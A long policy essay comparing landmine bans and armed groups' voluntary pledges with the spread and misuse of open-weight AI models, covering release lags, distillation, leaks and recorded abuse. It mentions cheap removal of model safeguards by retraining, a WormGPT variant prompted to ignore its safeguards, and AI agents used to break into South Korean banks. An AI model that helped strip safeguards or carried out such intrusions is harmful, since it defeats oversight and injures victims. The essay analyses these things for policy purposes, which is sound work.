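Armed groups cannot join the treaty, whereas Russia and Myanmar could but have chosen not to. These are different failures, though people often cite both as evidence that the ban doesn't work. States' refusal to join now seems to be adding more to the rise in casualties than armed groups' exclusion. Landmine Monitor (2025) attributed the rise in 2024 mainly to countries in conflict, particularly ones outside the treaty.

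Russia has used antipersonnel mines extensively in Ukraine since invading in February 2022. Landmine Monitor also reports that Myanmar's army has increased its use over the past two years, and that Iran and North Korea have laid mines along their borders. None of these governments has joined the Ottawa Treaty, so they have not broken it.

Ukraine is a party to the Ottawa Treaty, but in July 2025 it notified the United Nations that it was suspending the treaty's operation while the war lasts, which the treaty does not allow. Withdrawing would not have released Ukraine during the war either, because a withdrawal does not take effect while the departing country is engaged in armed conflict. Landmine Monitor found increasing signs that Ukraine was using antipersonnel mines in 2024 and 2025, though the scale is unclear.

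Five other members left legally. The withdrawals of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania took effect on 27 December 2025, Finland's on 10 January 2026 and Poland's on 20 February 2026. All five cited the threat to their security, and most named Russia. But Landmine Monitor reports that earlier, in January 2024, the commander of Latvia's armed forces said there were "far more efficient and modern weapon systems than landmines". It also reports that in December 2024 his Estonian counterpart told a parliamentary committee that there was no current need to leave.

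The new stockpiles could be large. Teknisk Ukeblad's *Mørkt år for minerydding* (2026), citing figures from the charity Norwegian People's Aid, reports that Poland plans to buy nearly 15 million mines from its own manufacturers and Finland plans to make a million from 2028. Together that would be more than a quarter of the number the treaty's members have destroyed. Neither country has an insurgency, so armed groups are unlikely to get these mines soon. But mines can be stored for decades, and armed groups can capture them if a civil war breaks out, as they have from the army in Myanmar.

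### How much of this the treaty caused

Comparing the years before and after the treaty can't settle how much it achieved, because much of the change began before it. The United States banned mine exports five years before the treaty opened for signature, and Landmine Monitor credits the end of the trade to the wider campaign against mines as well as to the stigma the treaty created. The treaty could not have started the decline in the trade, though it may have helped keep the trade from resuming over the next quarter of a century.

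Comparing members with non-members has a different flaw. The governments that found it easiest to join were probably those that wanted mines least, and some would have destroyed their mines anyway. States outside the treaty also routinely destroy old mines when they clear out obsolete ammunition. So the treaty can't account for all 55 million mines destroyed. It probably accounts for some, since it set a four-year deadline and led members to destroy mines that their armies might otherwise have kept.

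Ten of the 13 countries where armed groups recently used mines are States Parties. This isn't evidence that membership makes no difference or makes things worse, because most countries are members. When Landmine Monitor published its 2025 edition, the treaty had 166 States Parties and 31 countries were outside it. Armed groups were using mines in about 6 percent of the member countries and 10 percent of the others. These figures don't show that membership helps either, because three countries are too few to support a comparison, and whether a country has a war matters much more than whether it has joined the treaty.

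A better test of the treaty is where armed groups get their mines. If it cut off factory-made mines, groups in member countries should rely on homemade ones, and groups that still get factory-made mines should get them from states outside the treaty. The evidence from Colombia, the Sahel, Myanmar and Iran mostly fits. India fits less well. It is outside the treaty and has one of the world's largest stockpiles, yet its insurgents make their own mines, which suggests that some groups in member countries would have done the same without the treaty.

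So the treaty probably changed the kind of mine that some armed groups can get. It is much harder to tell whether it changed how many they lay. Wars have started and ended since 1999 for unrelated reasons, and some groups have given up mines under pledges to Geneva Call, which would lower use without any change in supply. Armed groups in some places would probably have laid more mines if factory-made ones had been easy to get, because building a mine takes time and skill and can kill the person doing it. But a well-organised group seems able to build a great many, judging by the 1,007 incidents in Colombia in a single year.

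## Armed groups that renounced mines through Geneva Call

Since 2000, armed groups have been able to sign Geneva Call's Deed of Commitment, a promise much like the Ottawa Treaty's. Geneva Call is a Swiss non-governmental organisation that grew out of the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, after campaigners realised that mines would not disappear unless armed groups gave them up too. Because the Deed is voluntary, the signatories' record helps to show whether a rule written for states can influence people it does not bind.

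### What a group promises

Geneva Call approaches armed groups with mainly political aims, including guerrillas and unrecognised governments. Each armed group's leaders sign the deed, usually in the room in Geneva's city hall where governments adopted the first Geneva Convention in 1864. Geneva Call and the canton of Geneva also sign, and the canton keeps the document.

A group that signs Geneva Call's standard deed renounces all use, production, stockpiling and transfer of antipersonnel mines "under any circumstances". The deed defines these mines more broadly than the treaty does, covering devices that "effectively explode" when a person comes near or touches them, whatever their makers intended. This includes anti-vehicle mines that a person's weight can set off. Unlike the treaty, the deed makes no exception for keeping a few mines for training.

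Signatories agree to help clear mines, to order and train their fighters to comply, and to discipline those who disobey. They must let Geneva Call inspect any area where there may be mines. Under Article 6, signing does not affect a group's legal status.

The deed's only penalty for a breach is in Article 7, which lets Geneva Call publicise the breach. Bongard and Somer report that, at a meeting of signatories, several representatives suggested that the other groups should condemn a violator or expel it from the deed. The deed is also weaker than the treaty in that it sets no deadline for destroying stockpiles.

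### How Geneva Call checks

Groups report on themselves, using a form modelled on the one States Parties fill in. By February 2012, 38 of the 41 signatories had reported, and the other three had dissolved soon after signing. Geneva Call compares the reports with information from governments, journalists, local campaigners and ceasefire monitors.

Geneva Call also visits the groups, and because each group consents to inspections when it signs, Geneva Call can decide for itself when to investigate. Under the Ottawa Treaty, sending a mission to a state suspected of a violation takes a majority vote of the States Parties. By 2012 they had never sent one, nor had they used the formal procedure for asking a government to explain itself. Thailand invoked that procedure against Cambodia in July 2025, according to Landmine Monitor.

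Geneva Call had visited 29 of its 41 signatories by 2012, and no group had ever refused a visit. Seven of the other twelve had dissolved soon after signing. For the remaining five, the government of the country concerned had denied access.

Geneva Call investigated an alleged delivery of mines to Puntland, a self-governing region of Somalia whose authorities had signed the deed in 2002. In 2006, UN arms monitors reported that Ethiopia had sent Puntland 180 antipersonnel mines, which both sides denied. In July 2007 the commander of Puntland's forces let Geneva Call search the stores in several camps that the monitors had named. The team confirmed that 48 antipersonnel mines declared in 2004 were still there, and found no sign of the delivery. Deminers destroyed those 48 mines in 2008 and later another 460, almost ten times the declared stock. Bongard and Somer concede that it is very hard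 to know whether a group has declared everything. But the treaty's other members never sent a mission to Ethiopia, the alleged supplier, even though it is a State Party.

### The record

Geneva Call's deed renouncing mines had 34 signatories in October 2007 and 41 in February 2012. Droege and Brehm put the number at 54 in March 2025. These totals make the deed look more widespread than it is, because 16 of the signatures came from Somali factions in a single month and 19 of the 41 groups were no longer active by 2012.

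By then signatories had destroyed more than 20,000 stockpiled mines. *Engaging Armed Non-state Actors in a Landmine Ban* (Bongard, 2008) reports that the Polisario Front, the independence movement in Western Sahara, destroyed more than 3,300 of them in 2007. The total is tiny compared with the 55 million the treaty's members have destroyed, but a mine held by rebels during a war is probably more likely to be laid than one in a European depot.

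Geneva Call had asked six signatories to answer allegations that they had broken the deed. All six replied, four of them after investigating their own forces. Geneva Call found conclusive evidence in only one case that a signatory had broken the ban on using, making or acquiring mines. That is a good record if the checks were reliable, but Bongard and Somer, who both worked for Geneva Call, acknowledge serious gaps in them. It is very difficult to verify that a group isn't making mines when its members have explosives and know how to make them into mines. Mine-laying is easier to detect because people notice explosions, but it may be impossible to tell who laid the mines.

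The deed also seems to have influenced governments, which can more easily give up a weapon if their enemy has done so first. The Sudan People's Liberation Army signed in 2001, and Sudan's government, which was fighting it, ratified the Ottawa Treaty two years later. Geneva Call's progress report quotes a former director of UNMAS, who gathered from senior officials that they would not have felt able to ratify if the SPLA had not signed.

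### The Moro Islamic Liberation Front

The Moro Islamic Liberation Front (MILF), which fought the Philippine government for control of Muslim areas on the southern island of Mindanao, was one of the first groups to sign, in March 2000. It had been using mines to defend its camps. In a teaching case by two law students, Hickey and Schladt, the MILF leader Murad Ebrahim recalls that some commanders saw no need to sign. He answered that "if we continued to use landmines, our people suffer". The MILF also regarded mines as contrary to Islam.

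Allegations followed almost immediately, and Geneva Call sent a mission in April 2002. The government, citing security, did not let the mission's foreign members, including its technical experts, travel to the sites. The team still met the MILF, which admitted using homemade bombs that a fighter set off by pulling a string. The MILF thought the deed allowed these bombs because a person chose when to set them off. The mission pointed out that a passer-by could also set one off by walking into the string, which would make it an improvised mine. After consulting its leaders, the MILF agreed to stop using such bombs. The copy of the deed that Hickey and Schladt reproduce is dated 7 April 2002, during the mission, so the MILF seems to have signed again.

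The harder test came in 2008, when the Supreme Court struck down an agreement that would have given the MILF control of more than 700 areas. Fighting resumed, and the army and police accused the MILF of laying mines. Geneva Call got the details from the government and asked the MILF about each incident. The MILF denied taking part in some and said that in others it had used weapons the deed permits. No neutral party could settle the matter, because most civilians had fled.

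Geneva Call then proposed a joint investigation, and the MILF quickly agreed. Geneva Call argued to the government that assisting the inspectors would help it meet its duty under the Ottawa Treaty to ensure the ban was respected on its territory. The state's treaty obligation thus helped to open a rebel army's conduct to inspection. But the government did not give final clearance until both sides had suspended operations in July 2009, and the team arrived that November, more than a year after the first allegations.

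The investigators had to establish whether anyone had used antipersonnel mines, whether it was the MILF, and whether its commanders knew or should have known. Representatives of both sides' ceasefire committees travelled with them. The investigators found mine use in two incidents and probable use in a third. They could not prove who was responsible, because several armed groups were active in the area, but they thought forces associated with the MILF had likely been involved in one incident. Jesus Domingo, a Philippine foreign affairs official, said that the military "would have liked more definitive conclusions". The MILF was also disappointed, because the report did not clear it.

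The MILF then drafted General Order Number 3 to teach its fighters about the ban, and Geneva Call and a local institute helped spread it through the ranks. Domingo called the order a "real earnest effort" and thought the deed had helped build confidence between the two sides.

This is fairly good evidence that the deed had some effect. The MILF probably wouldn't have worked out by itself that its string-pulled bombs broke the ban, though it might have given up ordinary mines anyway, since it was negotiating for territory it hoped to govern. We can't tell from this case how many mines its fighters would otherwise have laid, or how closely they obeyed the new order.

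The MILF's decision also did not bind its rivals. In 2016 Philippine campaigners condemned the Bangsamoro Islamic Freedom Fighters, which had broken away from the MILF, for using improvised mines in Maguindanao, the province where the MILF had signed its deed in 2002. The two groups came from the same population and fought the same army, so their leaders' aims probably explain the difference better than the materials they could get.

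### Which groups sign

Renouncing mines is a small concession for a group that has little use for them. Of the first 34 signatories, Geneva Call lists 16 that had used mines or were alleged to have done so, which leaves 18 with no alleged history of use. Fourteen of the 34 reported having stockpiles. By late 2007, four had become part of a government and nine had dissolved or stopped fighting. These 13 would presumably have stopped laying mines even if they had never signed.

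Some signatories did have mines to give up. Geneva Call lists the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK) in Turkey and the Chin National Front in Myanmar among the groups that had made their own mines or allegedly done so. But Bongard and Somer think the heaviest users of mines were probably FARC in Colombia, the Tamil Tigers in Sri Lanka and the Karen National Liberation Army in Myanmar, and none of these was among the first 34 signatories.

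Some groups that relied on mines offered restrictions instead of a ban. Colombia's National Liberation Army (ELN) refused to sign, but announced in 2005 that it would map its minefields, warn villagers and remove mines that no longer served a military purpose. It also said it had cleared 15 kilometres of road. Two groups in Myanmar said they kept mines out of civilian areas. These promises resemble the rules of *Amended Protocol II* and suggest that the groups were unwilling to accept a total ban.

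Groups that want recognition are also more likely to renounce mines, which is another form of selection. Murad said that a 2001 agreement with the government, which included a promise not to use mines, "gave us the image of having respect for international law". Turkey has consistently opposed contact with the PKK because, as Bongard explains, it believes contact would give legitimacy to a group it considers terrorist. A group can want recognition and still promise sincerely, since wanting to look law-abiding gives it a reason to keep its word. This is also why publicity can work as a penalty. But the results are weak evidence about groups that don't want this kind of approval.

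The armed groups now laying mines mostly come from places where no group had signed Geneva Call's Deed of Commitment. In 2012 the signatories came from ten countries and territories, and only two of those, India and Myanmar, are among the 13 countries where Landmine Monitor reports recent use by armed groups. This could mean that signing the deed leads groups to stop using mines, or that the groups willing to sign are those to whom mines matter less.

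In the Sahel, the al-Qaeda affiliate JNIM has commanders and holds territory, but there is little sign that it wants the approval of diplomats in Geneva. Religion is not the obstacle, since the MILF gave religious reasons for its ban. Even if JNIM signed, inspection would be difficult because outsiders already struggle to verify incidents in the region. In Colombia, FARC's old leadership made peace, and most recorded mine use is now by dissidents, who largely rejected that settlement or took up arms again after it. Anyone seeking a signature would have to approach several rival commanders, each of whom might fear that signing would give the others an advantage.

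Six of the first 34 armed groups to renounce mines through Geneva Call came from Myanmar, including the Chin National Front. Other groups fighting the same army would accept only limits on mine use, or no restrictions at all. Many of the militias now active there formed after the 2021 coup, so they could not have signed during Geneva Call's early work. Those that have captured mines from the army may feel that they need them too much to destroy them.

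The number of signatures is a poor guide to mine use. Landmine Monitor reported confirmed use by armed groups in only four countries in 2010 and 2011, its lowest number up to then. Since then, 13 more groups have signed the deed, but the number of countries with confirmed use has more than tripled. Even so, a few groups that had made and used mines accepted a ban and inspections they had no legal duty to accept. This shows that armed groups' behaviour can be changed, but the effect on total mine use was probably small.

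### Who could make such a promise about AI

Geneva Call's method depends on leaders who can give orders and punish disobedience. The group must also have territory or premises that inspectors can find and reach, and it must care what outsiders think, because bad publicity is the only penalty.

Most private misusers of AI lack at least one of these. A fraud gang that writes its messages with an open-weight model may have a boss, but it hides from anyone who might inspect it, and it has no reputation to lose because its victims don't know its name. A lone attacker has no organisation that others could negotiate with, and may go unnoticed until after the attack. Some terrorist organisations are more like the MILF, with commanders, territory and political aims. However, mines are already hard to trace because they are small, and files are much easier to hide, so an inspector could not confirm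 that such a group had deleted every copy of a model.

Websites that host open-weight models are better candidates, and so are some online communities that alter models and publish the results. Both are closer to suppliers than to misusers. A hosting site has administrators who can delete files and ban users, and it may have investors or payment companies it doesn't want to lose. A community of volunteers is more loosely organized, but its moderators can remove posts, and members who publish under pseudonyms may still value their reputations.

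If a site promised not to host models retrained to make nude images of real people, outside testers could download a listed model and try it the same afternoon, without waiting a year for an army's permission. Getting the site to admit a breach might be harder. The MILF could tell investigators about its string-pulled bombs at little extra risk, since its members were already rebels. A company that admits hosting illegal material could give prosecutors evidence against it, depending on local law on hosts' duties.

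The sites most willing to sign would probably be those that already remove such models, while a site that attracts users by having no rules would refuse. Refusals would also do more damage than they do with mines. If the MILF stops laying mines, the villagers near its camps are safer even if a rival group continues elsewhere, but a model removed by nine hosting sites is still available to anyone who knows of a tenth that keeps it. Removal by the nine might still deter people who would have tried the model only because it was easy to find.

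## How open-weight models reach users no developer controls

Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, but didn't publish the weights until July 27. Before then, it could still have withheld them or fixed a problem that somebody found. In the meantime, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested K3's hacking ability. They released their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on July 23, four days before the weights came out.

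Other recent models had a similarly short interval before their weights were released, which is the last chance anyone has to stop a release. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that Moonshot began selling access to K3.1 Pro on October 23 and put its weights on the hosting site Hugging Face in early November. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that in August the Chinese developer Z.ai delayed the weights of GLM-5.3 by two weeks for safety testing, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws.

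### From publication to a private copy

A developer usually uploads the weights to a hosting site together with a licence. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 License* (2026) grants permission free of charge to "any person" who obtains a copy. Some licences forbid particular uses, but a developer can't easily enforce those terms against someone it doesn't know about. *Beyond the Binary* gives the example of Meta, whose models were allegedly used for Chinese military purposes although the licence explicitly prohibited this.

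K3's weights take up 1.56 terabytes, so they fit on one two-terabyte drive and download in about three and a half hours over a gigabit connection. Many people who could never run K3 can therefore keep a copy. Companies can also offer the model from their own servers, as NVIDIA does.

People then change the copies, often by compressing them, which means storing each weight less precisely so that the model needs less memory. A weight often takes up 16 bits when training ends, and cutting that to four bits shrinks the file by three-quarters, usually with some loss of quality.

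Another change is further training, which adjusts the weights using new examples. A hospital might do this to make a model better at reading the hospital's records. The gains can be large. For instance, K3.1 Pro is K3 with much more training added at the end, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. Most private users can afford only much narrower changes. Further training can also weaken a model's safeguards unintentionally. Removing them on purpose is cheap. The US House Homeland Security Committee puts the cost for Z.ai's newest model at a few thousand dollars of computing.

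Someone may put an altered copy back on a hosting site under a new name, or into a product whose buyers never learn which model it uses. The committee, which spent seven months investigating American companies' use of Chinese models, compares this with the removal of Huawei equipment from American phone networks. That removal was slow and cost billions of dollars, but versions derived from a model are much harder to trace because, unlike a piece of equipment, they aren't in one particular place.

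### What the developer gives up

A developer that takes its model down cannot delete the copies other people have downloaded. Anyone who still has one can copy and share it, so a single remaining copy is enough to supply everyone again.

Along with its logs and its power to close accounts, the developer gives up other tools listed in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It can no longer run separate filters, improve the safeguards when someone finds a weakness, or withdraw the model, except for customers who use its own service.

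Users of open-weight models can also decline updates. Moonshot could make K3.1 Pro safer than K3, but people who prefer K3 can keep using it as long as they have a machine that runs it. The developer of a closed model can switch every customer to the new version overnight.

Legitimate users want much of this independence from the developer. AISI notes that a private copy sends no data back to the developer and that nobody can change or discontinue it. A company that builds a product on a closed model has to accept its supplier's decisions to change or discontinue the model. It would be difficult to give law-abiding users that independence while withholding it from criminals, since both download the same file.

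### Who can run the largest models

K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, or weights, according to *Kimi K3*, Moonshot AI's official description of the model. Most of them are in 896 groups called experts. The model uses 16 experts for each token (a word or part of one), so only about 104 billion parameters are active at a time, which reduces the amount of calculation. But the next token may use different experts, so the computer has to keep all 2.8 trillion parameters in fast memory.

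Moonshot stores most of these parameters at four bits, or half a byte, each. LLM Gateway's *Kimi K3 Open Weights Are Out* estimates that the weights alone take up about 1.4 terabytes of memory. Three servers, each with eight 80-gigabyte AI chips, could hold the full file with some memory left to run the model. Yotta Labs' *Kimi K3 Hardware Requirements* (2026) notes that Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips, but that is for a production service with many customers. If a chip rents for $3 an hour, the three servers would cost $72 an hour and the 64 chips $192. K3.1 Pro presumably needs the same hardware, since it is the same model with more training.

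Compressing K3 further doesn't help much, because Moonshot has already done most of the compression. Thunder Compute, which rents out AI chips, says that even the smaller versions made by volunteers need several data-centre chips, and that running K3 on a home computer is not feasible.

Small models can run on a single graphics card. Google DeepMind published Gemma 4 31B in April 2026. Its 31 billion parameters take up about 62 gigabytes at 16 bits each, which is too much for a gaming computer. Storing them at four bits each reduces that to about 16 gigabytes, which fits on a card with 24 gigabytes of memory and downloads in about 20 minutes over an ordinary broadband connection. If the card draws 450 watts and electricity costs 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, running the model costs nine cents an hour.

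People without a cluster can also pay someone else to run a large model. Moonshot charges $2 per million tokens that K3.1 Pro reads and $10 per million that it writes (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). At those prices, reading several novels' worth of text and writing a short book would cost about $3. Other open-weight models are cheaper. AISI had models attack a simulated company network, using up to 100 million tokens per attempt. At the developers' advertised prices, a full attempt cost about $85 with either of two closed Anthropic models, $46 with Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, though V4-Pro made less progress.

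Private actors can run small open-weight models without anyone's help, but this is only partly true of the largest models. Anyone can copy K3, but running it privately takes a cluster, which governments, large companies and some universities have, and which a well-funded criminal group could rent. A lone attacker at home has to choose between a small model and a hosting company that can monitor its customers and refuse to serve them. Hosting companies have weaker control than the original developer, because a customer refused by one can try another. Someone who rents the bare machines and installs a private copy is even harder to monitor, since the cloud company would normally see only the account and the bill.

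According to the summary in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the research group found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card had caught up with the best closed models from a year or less before. If that is still true, people with only a home computer can get each capability within about a year after the best closed models have it, without needing anyone to host the model.

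### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

People who can use the largest open-weight models have a shorter wait for new capabilities. The release lag is the time between a capability first appearing in a closed model and its appearing in an open-weight one. Researchers usually estimate it by giving both kinds of model the same tests and comparing when each kind reached the same score.

From January 1 to May 28, 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the leading closed models by an average of four months on Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks. For each day, Epoch measured how long it had been since the leading closed model was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. This method favors open-weight models, because one can score lower and still count as having caught up if the difference could plausibly be chance. When Epoch required a higher score,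 the average rose to six months.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka used a simpler method. He counted back from the day each model's weights became public to the first day a publicly available closed model had matched its score on an index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. K3 was 95 days behind and K3.1 Pro only 64. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind when its weights came out on December 1. If Chinese developers stopped publishing, the best open-weight model would therefore be about three months further behind.

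Raschka's figures measure the lag on the day of release, when it is shortest. The lag then grows until someone publishes a better open-weight model. By December 3, K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. Epoch's average is longer partly because it includes those waiting periods.

Hacking has had the most attention. AISI tested models on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and on the simulated company network, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. It found that open-weight models lagged closed ones by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. CAISI (2026) reached a similar result for GLM-5.2, rating it level with a closed model from four months earlier on hacking and one from six months earlier overall. Barry used Epoch's hacking index to assess GLM-5.3 in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Mozilla's *The State of Open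 Source AI* (2026) instead compares the length of the tasks that open and closed models can finish, measured by the time a person would need.

| Measured by | Ability | Open-weight model | Release lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General | Best on each day, January–May 2026 | 4 months on average (6 on the stricter test) |
| CAISI | General | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| Raschka | General | Kimi K3 | 95 days |
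| Raschka | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days |
| Raschka | General | Amazon Ergo | 175 days |
| Mozilla | Length of task | Open models overall | 4.4 months |
| AISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months |
| Barry | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI | Reasoning about furniture assembly | Open models overall | About 7 months |

The lag can vary between abilities much more than the table suggests, and a single lag for "AI" averages over that variation. The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* reports that K3 came first on a test of website coding, ahead of every closed model. But it solved only about 39 percent of the hardest problems on the FrontierMath benchmark, where some closed models solved close to 90 percent. In the AISI and CAISI tests, K3 never took full control of the target program in 41 attempts to exploit browser flaws, while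 the best closed models succeeded in about 20.

It is also unclear whether the lag is shrinking. AISI's figures suggest that it is, at least for hacking. But Epoch's average of four months is slightly longer than the three months it found for January 2023 to October 2025, and Raschka's figure for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, was 71 days, close to K3.1 Pro's. In mid-2026, Doubleword's *Prediction* (2026) extended the trend on one benchmark and projected, half-jokingly, that the lag would reach zero around December 3, 2026, but Raschka's figure for that date is 93 days.

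### Why the tests may be misleading

Public benchmarks probably make open-weight models look better than they are, because developers can tune their models to tests they have seen. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models lagged by four to six months on public tests but by eight to ten months on private ones. Epoch suspects that developers of open-weight models do more of this tuning than other developers do.

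Closed developers also keep some of their best models unreleased, so the published figures understate how far ahead they are. Defenders who get early access to one of these models have more time than those figures indicate.

Other errors make open-weight models look less capable than they are. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the models it tested, and thinks it slightly underestimated them. Attackers may try harder, and they have plenty of time because nobody can take back the weights they have downloaded.

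The tests also don't account for refusals. AISI and CAISI switched off the safeguards on American closed models before comparing them with K3, to measure what each model could do at its best. A criminal would have to use the public versions of those closed models, with the safeguards on. K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks in the tests. So K3 might be more useful to that criminal than a closed model that scored much higher, in which case the measured lag would overstate how far behind the criminal is.

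Averages can also hide sudden jumps. In September 2026, according to the House committee, an American developer reported that Z.ai's newest open-weight model could build complete exploits about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The committee concluded that nobody can still assume Chinese models are safely six months behind in hacking. Barry's estimate of six to seven months is a little longer, though the difference may only reflect different tests. K3's failure in every attempt at a full exploit in July seems more important. If both results are right, the best open-weight models went from failing at this task to doing it well in about two months.

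The importance of the same lag can also change over time. DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025, a lag not much longer than K3's in 2026. But Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody did economically valuable work with R1, whereas K3 and GLM-5.3 can do many of the coding tasks that customers pay Anthropic for. Likewise, a four-month lag in hacking ability matters far more once closed models can break into a company's network than when they can barely hack.

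### Copying a model through its answers

A developer can narrow the gap through distillation, which means sending a stronger model many prompts and training its own model to give similar answers. The developer doesn't need the stronger model's weights, and it avoids some of the cost of working out how to produce good answers. If it then publishes its own model's weights, some of what a closed model can do becomes available to everyone.

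In the case of K3, the White House accused Moonshot of distillation. The House committee says federal investigations found that major Chinese developers used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models. The evidence about particular models is weaker. Researchers at the software company Graphistry suggested that GLM-5.2 may be an "illegal distillation" of models from OpenAI and Anthropic, but Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) presents this as unproven, and Z.ai did not respond to Axios' request for comment.

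Distillation probably doesn't copy every ability equally well. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation may explain why K3 was so much weaker at hacking than at other tasks. That would make sense if the public versions of American models mostly refuse to write exploits, because there would be few such answers to copy. In that case, a closed model's refusals would also slow the spread of dangerous skills to open-weight models.

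Stopping distillation altogether might lengthen the release lag by less than American officials hope. Z.ai's GLM-5.1 is supposedly a distillation of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, but it outperformed Opus 4.6 on a private set of ten hacking scenarios, according to *Chinese models are sometimes better even if distilled*. A model that only imitated another would be unlikely to beat it, so either Z.ai added a good deal of training or the allegation is wrong.

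Developers of closed models can try to stop this copying, because it happens through accounts on their own services. For example, they can look for thousands of new customers sending similar prompts and close those accounts. These measures no longer help once the resulting model is public.

### Leaked and stolen weights

Weights can also get out without their developer's consent. In February 2023 Meta began giving the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted a public download link on an anonymous forum. In January 2024 an employee at a customer of the French developer Mistral leaked a compressed version of a Mistral model, as Mistral's chief executive confirmed. Both developers had already shared the weights with people outside the company, so neither leak required a break-in.

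Theft by hackers or spies would not necessarily give private users access to a model. A government or rival company that stole the weights of a leading closed model would have good reasons to keep them secret, such as keeping the model from its own competitors. Private users would get the model only if the thief published or sold it, or if someone stole it again. A criminal who wanted money or attention would be more likely to publish it.

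The size of the largest models gives them some protection against theft. A closed model as big as K3 would take hours to copy over a fast connection, and a security team might notice that much data leaving the network. But a successful thief would have an exact copy, with none of the weaknesses that distillation can leave. If the thief published it before the developer released the model, private users would have it before the developer's own customers did.

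## Recorded misuse of open-weight models by non-state actors

Many people who use AI to make sexual abuse imagery of children prefer open-weight models, because no company can see how they use the models. Other offenders seem to have less of a preference. The hacker behind one of the best-documented attacks of 2026 used both open-weight and closed models in the same campaign. For extremist violence and biological weapons, there is much less public evidence that any model made a difference, let alone an open-weight one.

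### Hacking and fraud

In late September and early October 2026, a hacker broke into several South Korean banks using ARTEX, a free Chinese program that directs a language model to find and exploit weaknesses in a network, and which its developer meant for security testing. Smalley (2026), in *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks*, calls the attacks the first known case of AI agents hacking the financial sector. The attacks exposed the personal data of at least 68,000 people at seven or more institutions. Most of those people were customers of Yegaram Savings Bank (about 40,000) or Shinhan Bank (about 25,000). Lee (2026) reports in *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* that the hacker got names, phone numbers, incomes and loan limits from Shinhan.

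Much of what outsiders know about the hacker's tools comes from the security company CrowdStrike's *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026). CrowdStrike linked the attacks to one internet address and found files that the hacker had left publicly accessible. According to *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (Coker, 2026), ARTEX ran mainly on DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, an open-weight model. The hacker also used Anthropic's coding program, Claude Code, sometimes running it on Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.3 or on Grok 4.6, a closed model from the American company xAI. It is unclear how much Anthropic's own models contributed.

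The weights of DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash are public, but the hacker probably didn't run a private copy. CrowdStrike thinks a reseller supplied access, according to Bot Mutiny's *Hacker Used ARTEX AI and Claude Agents to Target South Korean Banks* (2026). A reseller can keep logs and close accounts, so the hacker seems to have given up the main advantage an open-weight model offers a criminal. The public weights may still have helped indirectly, because any company can host the model and DeepSeek cannot vet those companies' customers. But the hacker was also willing to use Grok, and would probably have tried another model if DeepSeek's had been unavailable.

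The House Homeland Security Committee calls the attacks on South Korean banks an early warning about Chinese open-weight models. They are good evidence that such models can help with serious crimes, but much weaker evidence that the banks would have been safe if DeepSeek had kept its weights private.

It is also unclear how much skill the hacker needed. South Korea's president said that AI now lets people hack easily "even without specialized skills". But in one session the hacker asked for help writing the résumé of a 26-year-old security researcher, which would suggest some training if the details were true. Lee notes that the hacker had first entered a birth date that would make the person 19. The banks' defences may also have been weak, since the head of the country's financial regulator admitted that its response had been inadequate "even in some very basic areas".

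After the attacks, ARTEX's developer took down the program's public page and said there would be no more public versions, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese developer makes Artex AI agent closed-source after South Korean bank hack* (2026). People who had already downloaded the program can presumably keep using it, just as people can keep using a downloaded open-weight model after its developer withdraws it.

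Criminals have done similar things with closed models alone. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that one criminal had used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms. Anthropic's control over the model let it limit the damage by banning the accounts, but only after the thefts.

Fraud is harder to link to a particular model because the victim sees only the message, but the tools that criminals sell each other provide some evidence. In 2023 a seller advertised WormGPT, a chatbot for writing fraudulent emails, and said it was based on the open-weight model GPT-J. Two years later, researchers at the security company Cato Networks examined two newer chatbots sold under the same name. One ran on an open-weight model from Mistral. The other used Grok through xAI's API, with instructions meant to make it ignore its safeguards.

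### Sexual abuse imagery

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity, has legal permission to examine child sexual abuse imagery so that it can get it removed. It publishes some of the most detailed counts of any kind of AI misuse. IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026) counts 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos of child sexual abuse for 2025. That was 14 percent more than the year before, according to Euronews' *'Infinite violations'* (2026), but other measures rose much faster. The number of reports, for example, rose by 154 percent, according to The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026).

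| What IWF counted | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports containing realistic AI-generated abuse imagery | 193 | 491 |
| Realistic AI-generated images and videos | about 7,040 | 8,029 |
| AI-generated videos | 13 | 3,443 |

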